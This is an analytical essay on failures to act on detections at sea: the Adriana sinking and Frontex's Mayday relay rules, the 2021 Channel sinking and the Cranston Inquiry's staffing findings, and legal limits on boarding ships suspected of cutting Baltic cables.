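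In the model, the boat stayed inside NATO's surveillance area or Libyan territorial waters throughout its drift. It also probably entered Malta's search and rescue region for part of a day. If so, it was for a time in the region of a rescue centre that knew about it, which weakens the argument that Libya was always responsible for it.

The investigators then compared the modelled track with images from radar satellites, which can detect ships in the dark and through cloud. Lawrence Fox, a remote sensing specialist, found many ships in the images of 28 and 29 March, some between 20 and 38 nautical miles from the boat's estimated position. Heller and Pezzani also estimated from military statements and press reports that at least 38 naval vessels had operated off Libya at some point during the two weeks.

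The method is strongest for the first two days, when the recorded positions were recent. It can't distinguish a warship from a tanker or show what a crew knew. The date of the warship encounter comes from the survivors' count of days, and the evidence identifying the ship is weak. Gebre said the ship closely resembled a photograph of the *Borsini*, an Italian vessel, but he also remembered details that made him think it was French. NATO and the governments involved could have settled the question by releasing their ships' logs and positions. Strik asked for them but did not receive enough to identify the ship or the helicopter.

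### The *Adriana*

Twelve years later, the responsible centre was working and could be reached. At 08:01 on 13 June 2023, the Rome centre told its Greek counterpart in Piraeus, and Frontex, that a fishing boat with about 750 people on board was in Greece's search and rescue region. The boat, the *Adriana*, was on its way from Libya to Italy. Two children on board had reportedly died.

Frontex, which coordinates surveillance flights from a control room in Warsaw, diverted a plane that was already over the Ionian Sea. The *Final SI Report* (2023) by Frontex's Fundamental Rights Office gives the crew's observations from 09:47: more than 600 people filling both decks, no lifejackets, a calm sea, and a boat floating well and making about six knots. Ten minutes later the plane ran low on fuel and left. Frontex sent the sighting and pictures to the Greek authorities but did not call it a distress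 case or broadcast a Mayday relay.

At 13:18 Rome reported that the boat was adrift and mentioned seven people whom the Frontex report describes as dead in one passage and unconscious in another. At 14:54 Alarm Phone, a volunteer hotline for people in trouble at sea, wrote in an email that the boat could not sail and that babies were among the very sick. Frontex forwarded the email to the Greek authorities 25 minutes later.

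Greece responded but did not start a rescue operation. The coastguard sent a helicopter to look at the *Adriana* and asked merchant ships to give it food and water. The coastguard said one of its patrol vessels reached the boat at 19:40, while a tanker captain said it arrived nearly an hour earlier. Greek officials said that the people on board had repeatedly refused help and wanted to go on to Italy. Frontex's rights office answered that a refusal does not by itself release a state from its duty when other signs of distress are compelling.

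The coastguard at first said the boat had kept a steady course until its engine failed at 22:40. It later accepted that the boat had stopped for more than four and a half hours while ships passed supplies to it.

The *Adriana* capsized at about 23:05 and sank within 15 minutes. Some survivors say the patrol vessel caused the capsizing by towing the boat. The coastguard first denied attaching a rope, then admitted attaching one about three hours before the capsizing, but still denied towing. A passing yacht brought 100 of the 104 survivors ashore. The coastguard's rescue ship left port about 40 minutes after the capsizing and never reached the scene.

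Legal action against the coastguard came slowly. Greek police first arrested nine survivors on suspicion of smuggling, but in May 2024 a court in Kalamata dropped the case for lack of jurisdiction, because the boat had sunk in international waters. The coastguard declined to open a disciplinary investigation, so Greece's ombudsman began one. In May 2025 a prosecutor at the naval court in Piraeus brought charges against 17 members of the coastguard, including the patrol vessel's captain.

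### Waiting for permission to fly

At 16:35 on 13 June, Frontex asked the Greek authorities for news and offered to send an aircraft back. It offered a drone at 21:34 and again at 21:52. The Greek authorities did not answer any of these messages. The European Ombudsman, the EU's watchdog on maladministration, counted four unanswered offers, according to the International Ombudsman Institute's *Ombudsman calls for changes to EU search and rescue rules*. Frontex's rights office counted three made before the wreck.

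Frontex waited because the rescue centre for a region decides whether a boat is in distress and who takes part in the response. According to the European Ombudsman's *Decision on how the European Border and Coast Guard Agency (Frontex) complies*, once a national centre is coordinating an emergency, Frontex sends an aircraft only with that centre's permission, or if the aircraft's existing route passes the scene and the centre has neither rerouted it nor closed the airspace.

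The Greek authorities did use the drone that evening, to look for a sailing boat with about 50 people on board. Frontex found it adrift south of Crete. Those people also needed help, so the request itself was not unreasonable. But at 21:52 Frontex told the Greek authorities that the sailing boat was floating properly, and it kept the drone there until 23:20 while it waited for an answer. Frontex's rights office notes that the agency was free to redirect a drone already in the air within the approved flight area, and the *Adriana* was inside that area. Frontex first used that freedom a quarter of an hour after the *Adriana* capsized.

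By then it made little difference, because the drone needed more than four hours to get from Crete to the wreck and would have arrived too late even if it had left at 21:34. Only the offer at 16:35 could have put an aircraft overhead in time. The aircraft could have shown Frontex that the boat had stopped and that hundreds of people were aboard without lifejackets as night fell. It couldn't have picked anyone up, but that evidence would have strengthened the case for a Mayday relay.

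### The missing rule on Mayday relays

The European Ombudsman, then Emily O'Reilly, opened an inquiry in July 2023 and closed it in February 2024. She found that Frontex had broken no applicable rule but had no written rules on when to issue a Mayday relay. The leader of the team on duty decides, with advice from a national rescue expert. Frontex told her that it issues a relay when it can verify for itself that lives are in imminent danger and believes the responsible centre is unaware of the emergency or is not already responding. When the plane found the *Adriana*, the boat was moving and Greece already knew about it, so Frontex's criteria for a relay were not met.

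According to the rights office, team leaders had in the past also treated a boat as being in imminent danger if it was adrift at nightfall and the aircraft had to leave without knowing whether anyone would find it again. They also asked whether there were doubts about the effectiveness of the help. Both points would have favoured a relay by the evening of 13 June. But team leaders also asked whether they could "safely" assume that a centre had taken over even without explicit confirmation, which allows them to treat silence as a handover. It was reasonable to assume that the centre in Piraeus knew about the *Adriana*, but much less safe to assume that it was preparing a rescue.

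Frontex also said that it could not base a relay on information it had been unable to verify. The reports that the boat was adrift came from Rome and Alarm Phone, and Frontex could check them only with another flight. It was still waiting for Greek permission to make that flight, so the need for verification and the need for permission together prevented it from acting on the most serious reports it had.

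There were also reasons for restraint, because a relay obliges nearby ships to help and a premature one can disrupt a response already under way. Piraeus had sent ships to the *Adriana*. The Ombudsman also noted two earlier cases in which Frontex had issued a relay and the responsible centres had apparently not started a rescue operation. She therefore considered Frontex's general approach appropriate and asked it to put this approach in writing. The rights office went somewhat further and said Frontex should weigh a relay more thoroughly in similar cases, above all when the national authorities do not say what they are doing.

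Communication needed to improve as well as guidance. A Greek coastguard officer on duty in the Warsaw control room as a rescue expert was in contact with Piraeus but had no access to the details of its response. The rights monitor assigned to the flights received an afternoon update that flagged nothing unusual about the boat. The monitor reached the control room at about 06:30 the next morning, more than seven hours after the wreck.

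The European Ombudsman suggested that Frontex make its flights conditional on better cooperation. Governments that want the surveillance would have to respond officially to Frontex's offers of help, explain any refusal and report on how they were handling emergencies. If a country's authorities seriously or systematically failed in their rescue duties, Frontex's director should consider suspending operations there. This is a serious threat in principle, but carrying it out would also remove the aircraft that find boats and record what coastguards do.

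In a letter to the European Parliament, the European Ombudsman (2024) also called for an independent commission of inquiry into deaths in the Mediterranean and for a change in the law to give Frontex a more active role in rescue. A Frontex spokesperson told The Brussels Times that the agency was reviewing her suggestions (*European Ombudsman confirms system failure in search and rescue operations at sea*). Frontex later sent her a formal reply (European Ombudsman, *How the European Border and Coast Guard Agency (Frontex) complies*, 2024).

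### Confusion or policy

Strik and O'Reilly both attribute these deaths largely to poor coordination. In 2011 there was a gap between regions, and in 2023 an agency with aircraft depended on a national centre that did not answer. On this view, clearer duties and better communication would save lives.

Heller, Pezzani and the research group Liminal argue that surveillance at sea is working as intended, because it leads to interception. An aircraft finds a boat, Frontex passes the position to the responsible rescue coordination centre, and if the boat is in Libya's search and rescue region, a Libyan patrol vessel can take the passengers back to the coast they left. A European ship could not lawfully do the same, because the European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2012 that Italy had violated the rights of people it had returned to Libya. Libyan patrols have returned tens of thousands of people,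 and Frontex has expanded its aerial surveillance.

Returns on that scale seriously challenge the idea that detections simply get lost, but they do not prove the whole argument. An interception after a sighting does not show that the sighting caused it, because a patrol vessel might have found the boat anyway. Measuring the effect of the flights would require comparing similar boats that Frontex did and did not see. Interception can also keep people from drowning, even though it returns them to the country they were fleeing. The growth in aerial surveillance shows that Frontex invested in watching the sea, which is compatible with either explanation.

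Frontex argues that the law requires it to alert the responsible centre. The treaty on search and rescue does require this, and the Ombudsman accepted that only the centre can launch and coordinate a rescue. But this duty does not prevent Frontex from informing others, and it already copies its sightings to other relevant centres. A Mayday relay also reaches merchant ships and charity rescue vessels, whose crews could take the passengers to a safe port. Frontex's duty to inform Libya therefore does not explain why a nearby charity ship might not receive the information.

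The record does not support the strongest version of the policy argument, that European states prefer to let boats sink. Italy rescued about 2,000 people in the same three days of March 2011 in which it left this boat to others. Ships under NATO command helped save hundreds of people during the Libyan operation. On the night the *Adriana* sank, the Greek authorities mounted a rescue for the sailing boat off Crete.

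A weaker claim, that states have had reasons to leave responsibility unclear, is much more plausible. Heller and Pezzani describe a long dispute between Italy and Malta over where rescued people should land. Under EU rules, the country of first entry normally handles an asylum claim, so a coastal state that accepts a rescue may become responsible for the passengers' claims. Private crews also had reasons to keep away. Italian authorities prosecuted the crew of the *Cap Anamur*, an aid ship, after a rescue in 2004, and Tunisian fishermen after another in 2007. The courts eventually acquitted them, but the trials took years, and the defendants went months without their vessels. The fishermen who hauled in their nets in 2011 may have known of such cases.

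Confusion and policy are therefore more compatible than the dispute suggests. Confusion explains how an alert could reach so many people in 2011 without any of them taking charge, and incentives help to explain why governments tolerate that confusion. The *Adriana* case is evidence against confusion as the only explanation, because everyone knew that Greece was responsible. But it does not prove that Greek officers wanted to avoid a rescue, because they may have believed the passengers' refusals or feared that a transfer at sea would capsize the boat. The explanations the coastguard gave at the time are weaker evidence because it had to correct them.

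### Owner, handover and silence

Anyone checking a monitoring regime should first ask who must act on each alert. Responsibility should belong to a single post with someone on duty, and the rules should specify who takes over when that post can't function. In 2011 the plan assigned the boat to Tripoli, which was not answering. A useful test is to ask each office separately who was responsible for a few old alerts, ideally ones from the border between two areas. If two offices name each other, the regime has the same gap that Rome and Malta had.

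Naming an owner also gives everyone else a reason to stand back. Frontex deferred to Piraeus because Piraeus was in charge. The owner should therefore confirm each handover, and until then the sender should remain responsible, as the maritime guidelines already recommend for the first rescue centre contacted. When confirming, the owner should state what it will do and by when. Frontex would have learned nothing new from a bare acknowledgement, but if Piraeus had said that it was sending food and did not plan to take anyone off, Frontex could have questioned the plan before dark. The sender should be equally specific about the help needed when starting a handover. Rome asked NATO to report any sighting, although the boat needed a ship to come to its aid.

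Finally, the regime needs a rule for when the owner does not answer, with a time limit and a next step that the sender can take without further permission. Frontex made its first offer about six and a half hours before the *Adriana* capsized. If one hour of silence had counted as consent to a flight, Frontex could have started preparing a plane at 17:35, before the Greek authorities asked for the drone off Crete. Under such a rule, aircraft will sometimes fly where nobody needs them, and a crowded scene can be dangerous. After the wreck, for example, the Greek authorities closed the airspace and turned down further flights. But an owner with good reasons to keep others away can prevent the flight by answering the message.

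## Staffing the response: the Channel sinking of November 2021

Even when everyone knows which office must act, that office needs enough staff to do the work. In the early hours of 24 November 2021, Britain's HM Coastguard took on the case of a migrant boat in the English Channel. Within half an hour a vessel was ordered to go to it, but the boat sank. Only two of the 33 or more people on board survived, and some of the others were still alive when the search ended.

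Two British investigations reconstructed the night. The Marine Accident Investigation Branch's *Report on the investigation into the flooding and partial sinking* (2023) follows the calls almost minute by minute. The Cranston Inquiry (2026), a public inquiry led by the former judge Sir Ross Cranston, examined why the response failed. Neither had access to evidence held by the French authorities.

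### The night by the clock

Smugglers launched the inflatable boat from a beach near Dunkirk at about 21:00 GMT on 23 November. After three or four hours it began taking on water.

At 01:06 the French rescue coordination centre at Gris-Nez told its counterpart in Dover about a boat just outside British waters carrying 33 people, eight of them children. Dover logged it as incident Charlie and passed the position to Border Force, which carried out about 90% of small-boat rescues. At 01:30 Border Force assigned the cutter *Valiant*, which was in Dover harbour.

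At 01:48 Gris-Nez transferred a call from the boat. Dover's search and rescue mission coordinator, the officer in charge of the response, answered it himself and spoke for about 20 minutes with a 16-year-old passenger, over a lot of shouting. The boy said they were "in the water" and needed help immediately. While they spoke, a WhatsApp message from another phone on the boat gave a position on the British side of the Channel.

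The call convinced the coordinator that the emergency might be real, and at 02:27 he broadcast a Mayday relay. The French warship *Flamant* was about three nautical miles from the position, or 15 minutes away. The *Valiant* had left harbour only five minutes earlier, according to the inquiry, and was about 40 minutes away. The coordinator expected the *Flamant* to carry out the rescue, but it did not respond. Few merchant ships answered, and none made an effective offer of help.

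The passengers probably entered the water between 03:12 and 03:33. The *Valiant* reached the Mayday position at 03:24 and found nothing, most likely because the boat had drifted. A coastguard helicopter joined the search, and over the next few hours the two crews found three other boats, from which the *Valiant* took 98 people. None matched the description of Charlie, but the coordinator concluded that one of them was Charlie, and the *Valiant* ended its search at 06:46.

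At 12:57 the coastguard learnt that a French fishing vessel had found bodies off Calais. Rescuers recovered 27 bodies and two survivors. Four people are still missing.

### One qualified officer

HM Coastguard recommended three operational search and rescue staff at Dover for that season. On the night of the sinking, the coordinator was the only fully qualified member of the team. His two colleagues were trainees. One was partly qualified and counted as operational, and the other was not yet operational but was doing operational work without proper supervision.

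The coastguard knew about the shortage beforehand. At a planning meeting on 22 November, someone objected that two operators were too few for the coming nights, and the coastguard emailed staff asking for volunteers. A coordinator from another station who was due to help during the day agreed to start at 05:00, but the Dover team had no extra officer when Charlie called.

From 23:15 until about 01:30, the coordinator covered breaks at the desk that monitors shipping in the Dover Strait, while a national coastguard centre at Fareham, in Hampshire, took over his rescue duties. He returned to his own job less than 20 minutes before the call from Charlie, then spent 20 minutes on the phone when he should have been keeping track of every boat. He got no break in a 12-hour shift and told the inquiry that he felt overwhelmed and fatigued. A more senior officer should have reviewed his decisions,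 but there were too few officers at that level too, and staff at Dover were too busy to pass on the information needed for a review.

The coastguard had more staff on duty nationally than it required. Fareham answered some of the calls and logged incidents for Dover. Sharing work this way works well when each case is separate, but reports of small boats overlap. Several passengers may ring from one boat, and callers on two different boats may give almost the same position. Someone has to compare the reports, which is harder when the people who took the calls are in different buildings.

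### Why overload arrives suddenly

A simple queue shows why a centre that usually copes can fail on a slightly busier night. Suppose that staff can finish μ cases an hour and that λ new cases arrive each hour, at random moments. The average time from a case's arrival to its completion is then

1 / (μ − λ) hours

With capacity for 10 cases an hour, the results are:

| Arrivals per hour | Share of capacity in use | Average time per case |
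|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 12 minutes |
| 8 | 80% | 30 minutes |
| 9 | 90% | 1 hour |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 hours |
| 10 or more | 100% | No limit: the backlog keeps growing |

Staff work on each case for six minutes on average, and the rest of the time the case is waiting. Cases queue even when staff have spare capacity overall, because calls come in bursts and staff cannot use quiet spells to answer later calls. The closer staff are to full capacity, the longer they take to clear each burst.

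Small losses of staff matter for the same reason. At eight arrivals an hour, cutting capacity from ten to nine doubles the average time to an hour. If capacity falls to eight, perhaps because one person in a team of five has gone to cover another desk, the backlog grows without limit.

This simplified model assumes a steady average rate of arrivals and a single team that takes cases in order. In practice, a rescue centre takes urgent cases first, and a surge eventually ends. Even after it ends, the backlog takes time to clear. If 12 cases an hour arrive for four hours, staff who can handle 10 an hour end up eight cases behind. When arrivals drop to eight an hour, they need another four hours to catch up.

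Real emergencies make matters worse than the formula suggests, because people who get no answer ring again, so delay produces more calls, and staff who fall behind start to do less for each caller. At Dover, staff routinely left information about small boats out of the incident system, or entered it late, because there were too many incidents. Such shortcuts keep the queue moving, so a manager who looked only at waiting times might not notice them.

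HM Coastguard's *HMCG review of incident of 24 Nov 2021* (2022) counts 99 small-boat incidents across the network on 24 November, or about four an hour. That average is a poor guide to the workload of Dover's three-person team in the busiest hour.

### Disbelief of callers

Many people in HM Coastguard believed that callers from small boats regularly exaggerated their distress. The belief had some basis, since The Independent reported that the accident investigators linked the mistake over Charlie to earlier calls that had turned out to be exaggerated. False positives produce this kind of alarm fatigue. But an overloaded inflatable in the Channel in November is dangerous whether or not its passengers exaggerate.

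The coordinator believed the first caller, but he and his colleagues treated later calls from the same boat less urgently, although a repeated call can mean the boat's condition is getting worse. The coastguard had taught staff in their general training to believe callers, but had not trained them to deal with a suspicion of callers that most of their colleagues shared.

Staff also had little chance to correct the belief. They could not reliably match callers to boats, so when a cutter found a dry, intact boat, they could easily take it as proof that a caller had exaggerated, even if the call had come from another boat. When the calls from Charlie stopped and nobody had found a sinking boat, the coordinator did not seriously consider that the calls might have stopped because everyone was in the water and their phones were submerged.

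### The phone and the lists

In October 2020 Dover introduced a mobile phone so that passengers could send their location by WhatsApp, but the phone was not connected to the coastguard's main communication system. HM Coastguard did not assess the risks of using it, train staff to monitor it or set a policy for doing so. Stuart Downs, who was an operations officer at Dover, describes small-boat work there as something people had picked up on the job (*Witness Statement of Stuart Downs*, 2024).

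On the night of the sinking, nobody answered calls at 02:04 and 02:10 from a number linked to Charlie. Someone took a three-minute call at 02:17, apparently against an oral instruction not to answer the phone, but made no record of it, so nobody knows what the caller said. Staff never logged a new position that arrived at 02:20, and they logged another, which arrived at 02:21, only at 03:28, four minutes after the *Valiant* had reached the Mayday position. By then, many of the passengers were probably in the water.

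The authorities also kept separate lists of boats. Dover had a spreadsheet, Border Force filled its own mainly from Dover's, and Gris-Nez emailed a French list that usually arrived late. By November 2021 Border Force could open Dover's spreadsheet online, which helped, but the coastguard's sea and air branches still used different versions of the incident software. That night, an updated French list suggested that three of Dover's incidents, including Charlie, might be the same boat. With so many possible duplicates, staff could easily believe that any boat the *Valiant* found was one they already knew about.

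### Vessels held back for the next day

Border Force and the Royal National Lifeboat Institution (RNLI), a charity that runs lifeboats, had more vessels available that night. The coastguard and Border Force were reluctant to send more than one because they expected many crossings the next day and already had too few vessels to respond to them. The coordinator did not call out an RNLI lifeboat for the same reason, although a lifeboat would have been better suited than the *Valiant* to picking people out of the water.

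Keeping a reserve can be justified, since a crew that works all night may not be able to rescue someone in the morning. The inquiry called this concern understandable. But the case for holding crews back weakened when Gris-Nez reported four boats close together carrying more people than the *Valiant* could hold. The inquiry found that the coastguard should then have considered sending another vessel, but that the shortage of staff and vessels prevented it. With a rule set in advance, such as calling a lifeboat once the reported passengers outnumber the places on the vessel already sent, the coordinator would not have had to make that judgement.

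The rescue helicopter might also have been more useful in reserve. The coastguard had planned a surveillance flight from 03:00 to 08:00, but the operator postponed it because fog was forecast, and then could not fly. With no contingency plan, commanders spent time working out what to do, then sent the rescue helicopter to look for boats. This used up its flying hours and left it unavailable for rescue later that morning.

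The helicopter crew did not know that a boat was sinking or that people might be in the water. They had orders to find several small boats, and they spaced the legs of their search pattern 0.7 nautical miles apart. That spacing suits a search for a boat, but in such poor visibility they would probably have had to fly directly over people in the water to see them. The search area probably contained the swamped boat. The captain told the inquiry that news of people in the water "does change things".

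### Risks reported upwards

Coastguard staff had repeatedly reported the shortages at Dover before the sinking and warned that a flawed response could lead to deaths. By August 2021 the organisation knew of "tiredness bordering on exhaustion" among staff there. These warnings were themselves detections that required a response from managers.

HM Coastguard belongs to the Maritime and Coastguard Agency, which the Department for Transport oversees through a sponsorship board. A document prepared for one board meeting mentioned the risk that small-boat crossings could overwhelm the coastguard, but there is no record that the board discussed it. Officials also held regular "small boats huddles" from July 2021 without keeping formal minutes, so the inquiry often could not establish what anyone had said.

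The warnings had some effect. Managers had planned to recruit more staff and create a dedicated migrant team at Dover, and were trying to obtain more aircraft, but none of this was in place by November. In the meantime, someone still had to decide how Dover would handle a busy night with its existing staff.

### A case closed by mistake

The *Valiant* took people from three boats. The coordinator decided that the second was Charlie but did not write this down or tell his colleagues. Nobody corrected the log entry that listed the first boat as Charlie. This entry may explain why the accident investigators in 2023 thought that staff had mistaken the first boat for the sinking one.

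The second boat clearly did not match what the coastguard knew about Charlie. But the coordinator no longer believed the reports of severe distress, so he did not treat the boat's better condition as evidence that it was not Charlie. The coastguard had also cancelled the Mayday relay before the *Valiant* was alongside any boat.

At the morning handover, the night team told the day team that Charlie was resolved. The system still showed it as open, but the day team, relying on the handover and the incorrect entries, formally closed it later that day. For more than six hours, nobody in Britain searched for the people in the water.

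### Whether the deaths were avoidable

The inquiry concluded that the loss of life was avoidable. In his closing statement, Cranston (2026) said only that some of the deaths were avoidable. This narrower wording fits the evidence better, because the missed chances differ in who controlled them and in how many people they might have saved.

The *Flamant* offered the best chance of rescue. The boat was still intact at the time of the Mayday relay, and the inquiry found that if the warship had gone to it, "many more and possibly all lives would have been saved". Dover had no authority over the ship. The coordinator told Gris-Nez by telephone that it was the closest government vessel, but he did not know he could ask the French to send it and did not ask. Rome had made a similar mistake in 2011, when it told NATO about a boat in distress without requesting a rescue. Nobody can say whether a request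 would have worked, because a French criminal investigation is still examining why the *Flamant* did not act.

A better search during the night would have improved the passengers' chances, but by an unknown amount. Michael Tipton, the inquiry's expert on cold-water survival, thought most passengers were probably still alive when the *Valiant* arrived at 03:24. The coastguard could have briefed both crews properly and planned a search for people in the water. It could not have improved the visibility, and a closer search would have covered less sea in the same time.

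The case against HM Coastguard is strongest for the hours after sunrise. Issa Mohamed Omar, a survivor, remembered about 10 people still alive in the morning, and Tipton thought a few had probably lived until early afternoon. By the coastguard's own calculation of survival times, the search should have continued at least throughout 24 November. Darkness was no longer an obstacle, and the helicopter found bodies easily that afternoon. The helicopter had no flying hours left for a morning search, so the coastguard would have needed other aircraft or vessels, but it did not look for any because it thought the incident was over.

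Cranston accepted that the smugglers exposed 33 people to a high risk of harm by putting them in an unsuitable boat. Dover also had no control over the weather, its own staffing level or the merchant ships that ignored the relay. It did control the decision to close the case, but left it to an exhausted officer whose work nobody was checking. Cranston attributed the failings to the system even where individuals had made mistakes, so his finding is a stronger criticism of the coastguard's leadership and the department above it than of the people on duty.

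### Eighteen recommendations

The inquiry also considered the UK's duties under the right to life. It made 18 recommendations, and in July 2026 the government accepted 15 in an interim response, the Department for Transport's *Cranston Inquiry Report* (2026).

| Recommendations | What the inquiry asked for | Government response |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4: small boats | Control the risks of splitting teams between sites; buy technology to reconcile duplicate reports; assess staff and vessels regularly and escalate shortfalls; train staff not to assume exaggeration | Accepted; 24 more staff at Dover, an identifier for each caller, training on bias |
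| 5–10: mass casualties at sea | Adopt and practise a triage procedure for many people in the water; consider proposing one internationally; give callers better survival advice; review the survival model; seek new equipment | Accepted; lifeboat crews use the triage tool, and the survival model stays the same |
| 11–13: structure | Update the law on the coastguard's functions; appoint an outside inspector; reconsider Border Force's rescue role | Undecided until a review of the Maritime and Coastguard Agency reports |
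| 14–17: working together | Agree roles with Border Force; hold joint exercises; write a mass rescue plan; refer ships that may have ignored a duty to help | Accepted; the agreement with Border Force is still in preparation |
| 18: publication | Publish what organisations do about the accident investigators' recommendations | Accepted; expected by May 2027 |

All 24 recruits were in post by May 2022, and every watch at Dover now has one team leader for small boats and another for other rescues. The department says no small-boat response has been split between centres since January 2024.

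Accepting a recommendation did not always lead to change, however. The government accepted the recommendation to consider an international proposal on triage, then decided that existing guidance already served the purpose. The technology for reconciling duplicate reports is still at the market research stage, although the identifiers let staff match callers to boats by hand. The recommendation for an outside inspector, which is still undecided, may matter most, because before the sinking the people who received the coastguard's own warnings did not act on them in time. Cranston also pointed out that his inquiry could not monitor whether the government carried out its recommendations.

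### Peak staffing and proof of rescue

Anyone checking a monitoring regime should compare its staffing with the workload in the busiest hour of its busiest recent days. The staffing figure should include only people qualified to do the work and exclude time lost to breaks, sickness and covering other desks. An exercise can simulate that hour, including several callers from the same boat and some who ring back. Unanswered calls, gaps in the log and missed breaks are early signs of overload. The regime should also specify how large a backlog must be before more staff are called in, and where they will come from overnight.

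Closed cases need a separate check. A coastguard officer giving evidence to the Cranston Inquiry (2025) cited the international search and rescue manual, under which the coordinator remains in charge until a rescue has taken place or further efforts would clearly be useless. The end of the calls meets neither condition. An auditor can sample closed cases and check what evidence linked the people rescued to the callers. The number on board, the state of the boat and the callers' phone numbers should match the log, and a second officer should confirm that they do. A rescue crew can ask the people they take aboard which of them rang and from what number. If nobody did, the original case should stay open.

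## Securing the legal power to intervene: suspect ships on the high seas

Outside its own waters, a state needs a legal ground to stop a ship against the crew's wishes, and it often has none. Its officers may therefore have to let a ship pass even when they know its name, course and cargo. HM Coastguard faced no such legal barrier to searching the Channel for longer.

### How states track ships

Most large ships broadcast their identity, position, course and speed through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), a radio system meant to prevent collisions. Coastal stations and satellites pick up the signals, and companies sell the data. Crews enter some details by hand, including the draught, which is how deep the hull sits in the water. An increase in draught can show that a ship has taken on cargo. According to The Insider's *EU forces board Russian “shadow fleet” tanker* (2026), the tanker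 *Midag* reported a draught of 6 metres before loading at a Russian oil terminal in May 2026 and 14.7 metres afterwards.

A crew can switch AIS off or broadcast false data. Radar satellites partly make up for this. Analysts compare radar echoes from hulls with the AIS positions for the same moment, and an echo without a matching signal suggests a ship that is not broadcasting. The radar image shows the ship's position and rough length but not its name, and the satellite may not return for days. Patrol aircraft cover much less sea, but their crews can read the name on a hull, photograph the deck and call the ship by radio.

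### Flag states and sea zones

Under Article 92 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS), a ship on the high seas is subject to the exclusive jurisdiction of its flag state, the country where it is registered. Article 94 requires flag states to control their ships effectively, but some countries register ships for foreign owners and have little means or incentive to police them. A state that detects a violation may therefore have no power over the ship and may have to rely on a distant flag state with little interest in acting.

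A coastal state's powers shrink with distance from the shore:

| Zone | Outer limit | Main powers over a foreign merchant ship |
|---|---|---|
| Ports and internal waters | The coast | Almost full powers |
| Territorial sea | 12 nautical miles | The state's laws apply, but ships have a right of innocent passage, which limits arrests on board |
| Contiguous zone | 24 nautical miles | Checks related to customs, tax, immigration and health |
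| Exclusive economic zone | 200 nautical miles | Enforcement of rules on fishing and other resources, and of some pollution rules; otherwise much as on the high seas |
| High seas | None | Boarding on a few listed grounds, or with the flag state's consent |

On the high seas, Article 110 allows a warship to board a foreign merchant ship if there are reasonable grounds to suspect that the ship is engaged in piracy, slave trading or unauthorised broadcasting, that it has no nationality, or that it has the warship's own nationality despite showing another flag or none. The officers first check the ship's papers and may search further only if the suspicion remains. Other treaties add some powers, and a state may continue a chase that began in its own waters. But Article 110 does not include carrying sanctioned oil or dragging an anchor across a cable among the grounds for boarding.

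### Fishing vessels missing from public tracking

A coastal state may board and inspect foreign fishing vessels in its economic zone and arrest their crews, but much suspicious fishing can still go unanswered there. In *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea* (*Nature*, 2024), Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues compared satellite images from 2017 to 2021 with AIS records and estimated that about three quarters of the world's industrial fishing vessels were missing from public tracking. Many of these vessels were probably fishing legally, since some countries don't require them to carry AIS and some track them through closed systems. A missing signal is a reason to look at a vessel but doesn't prove an offence.

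Two studies published in *Science* in 2025 examined whether protected areas keep industrial fishing vessels out. Raynor and colleagues found little or no industrial fishing in areas that ban it fully or almost fully. Seguin and colleagues found industrial fishing vessels in nearly half of the coastal protected areas they studied. The results are compatible because many protected areas allow some industrial fishing. Strict bans may well deter vessels, but governments have often imposed them in remote waters where few vessels fished anyway.

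None of the three studies followed detections through to an inspection or a fine, so they do not show the response rate, which a fisheries agency would need to know. A satellite programme can look impressive even if no patrol boats are sent.

### The *Yi Peng 3*

In November 2024 the Chinese bulk carrier *Yi Peng 3* dragged its anchor along the Baltic seabed for a day and a half, over 180 nautical miles, according to an Associated Press report in The Washington Times (2025). Two data cables broke in Sweden's economic zone, one linking Finland with Germany and the other Sweden with Lithuania. The ship then anchored in international waters in the Kattegat, between Denmark and Sweden. It stayed for five weeks, watched but not seized, and left in late December.

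China let representatives of Sweden, Finland, Germany and Denmark board the ship, Lloyd's List (2025) reported. But it kept jurisdiction over the ship and prohibited criminal investigations and recorded interviews on board, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Swedish probe finds no conclusive evidence of deliberate cable damage* (2025). The Swedish police went only as observers and said they would not investigate there, DW reported.

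Sweden's accident investigators could not determine whether the crew had acted deliberately. Maritime Danmark's *Ingen beviser mod Yi Peng 3* quotes Jonas Bäckstrand, who led the investigation, as saying that much pointed to an accident but that a saboteur would try to avoid discovery. The Record noted that his agency's report also found the anchor gear largely undamaged, which counted somewhat against the anchor having come loose by accident. Sweden needed access to the crew and the ship's equipment to settle the question, and only China could grant it. Frontex similarly needed Greek permission for the flight that could have verified the reports about the *Adriana*.

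### The *Eagle S*

On 25 December 2024 the anchor of the *Eagle S*, a tanker registered in the Cook Islands, fell to the seabed in the Gulf of Finland. The times below come from the charges set out in *Judgment of the District Court of Helsinki in the Eagle S case* (2025). At about 12:26 the anchor damaged EstLink 2, a power cable between Finland and Estonia. The Finnish authorities contacted the ship at 15:20, and two of its officers wrongly reported that both anchors were up and secured. Between 18:04 and 18:44 the anchor damaged four telecommunications cables. The crew hauled in the chain at about 18:50, on Finnish orders.

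Finland then urged the crew to sail into its territorial sea, where its armed forces and coastguard boarded the ship, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Has the Eagle Landed?* (2026). Finland held the tanker until March 2025 and prosecuted the master and two other officers.

Both foreign-flagged ships damaged cables outside any territorial sea, so the law gave Finland no obvious advantage over Sweden. However, the *Eagle S* entered Finnish waters, while the *Yi Peng 3* stayed in international waters and China, its flag state, insisted on its rights. Finland also acted within hours. It may have been easier to confront a ship flagged in the Cook Islands than one flagged in China, but that is an inference from the outcome.

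Finland's response still came late for four of the five cables. More than two and a half hours passed between the officers' false answer and the next break. It is uncertain whether Finland could lawfully have boarded the ship in the economic zone during that time, and neither Finnish court had to decide the question. But a helicopter crew could have looked for a taut anchor chain without any legal power to board, although dusk and bad weather would have made the chain harder to see.

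### The Finnish rulings

The ship was in Finnish waters, but it was unclear whether Finland could try its officers, because the cables had broken before it arrived. The District Court dismissed the case on 3 October 2025. It accepted that the financial losses had occurred partly in Finland, which brought two of the alleged offences within Finnish criminal law. But under Article 97 of UNCLOS, only the flag state or a crew member's own country may prosecute after a collision or other "incident of navigation" on the high seas. The same rule applies in the economic zone. The court treated the case as an incident of navigation because it found that the anchor had fallen when its securing mechanism failed, and because the prosecutors did not accuse the officers of using the anchor to cut cables. It ordered Finland to pay about €193,000 towards the three officers' legal costs.

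Henrik Ringbom, a professor of maritime law, objected that a ship could now break cables without consequences if its flag state is indifferent (Martin, 2026, *Finland appeals court revives case against Eagle S Officers over cable breaks*).

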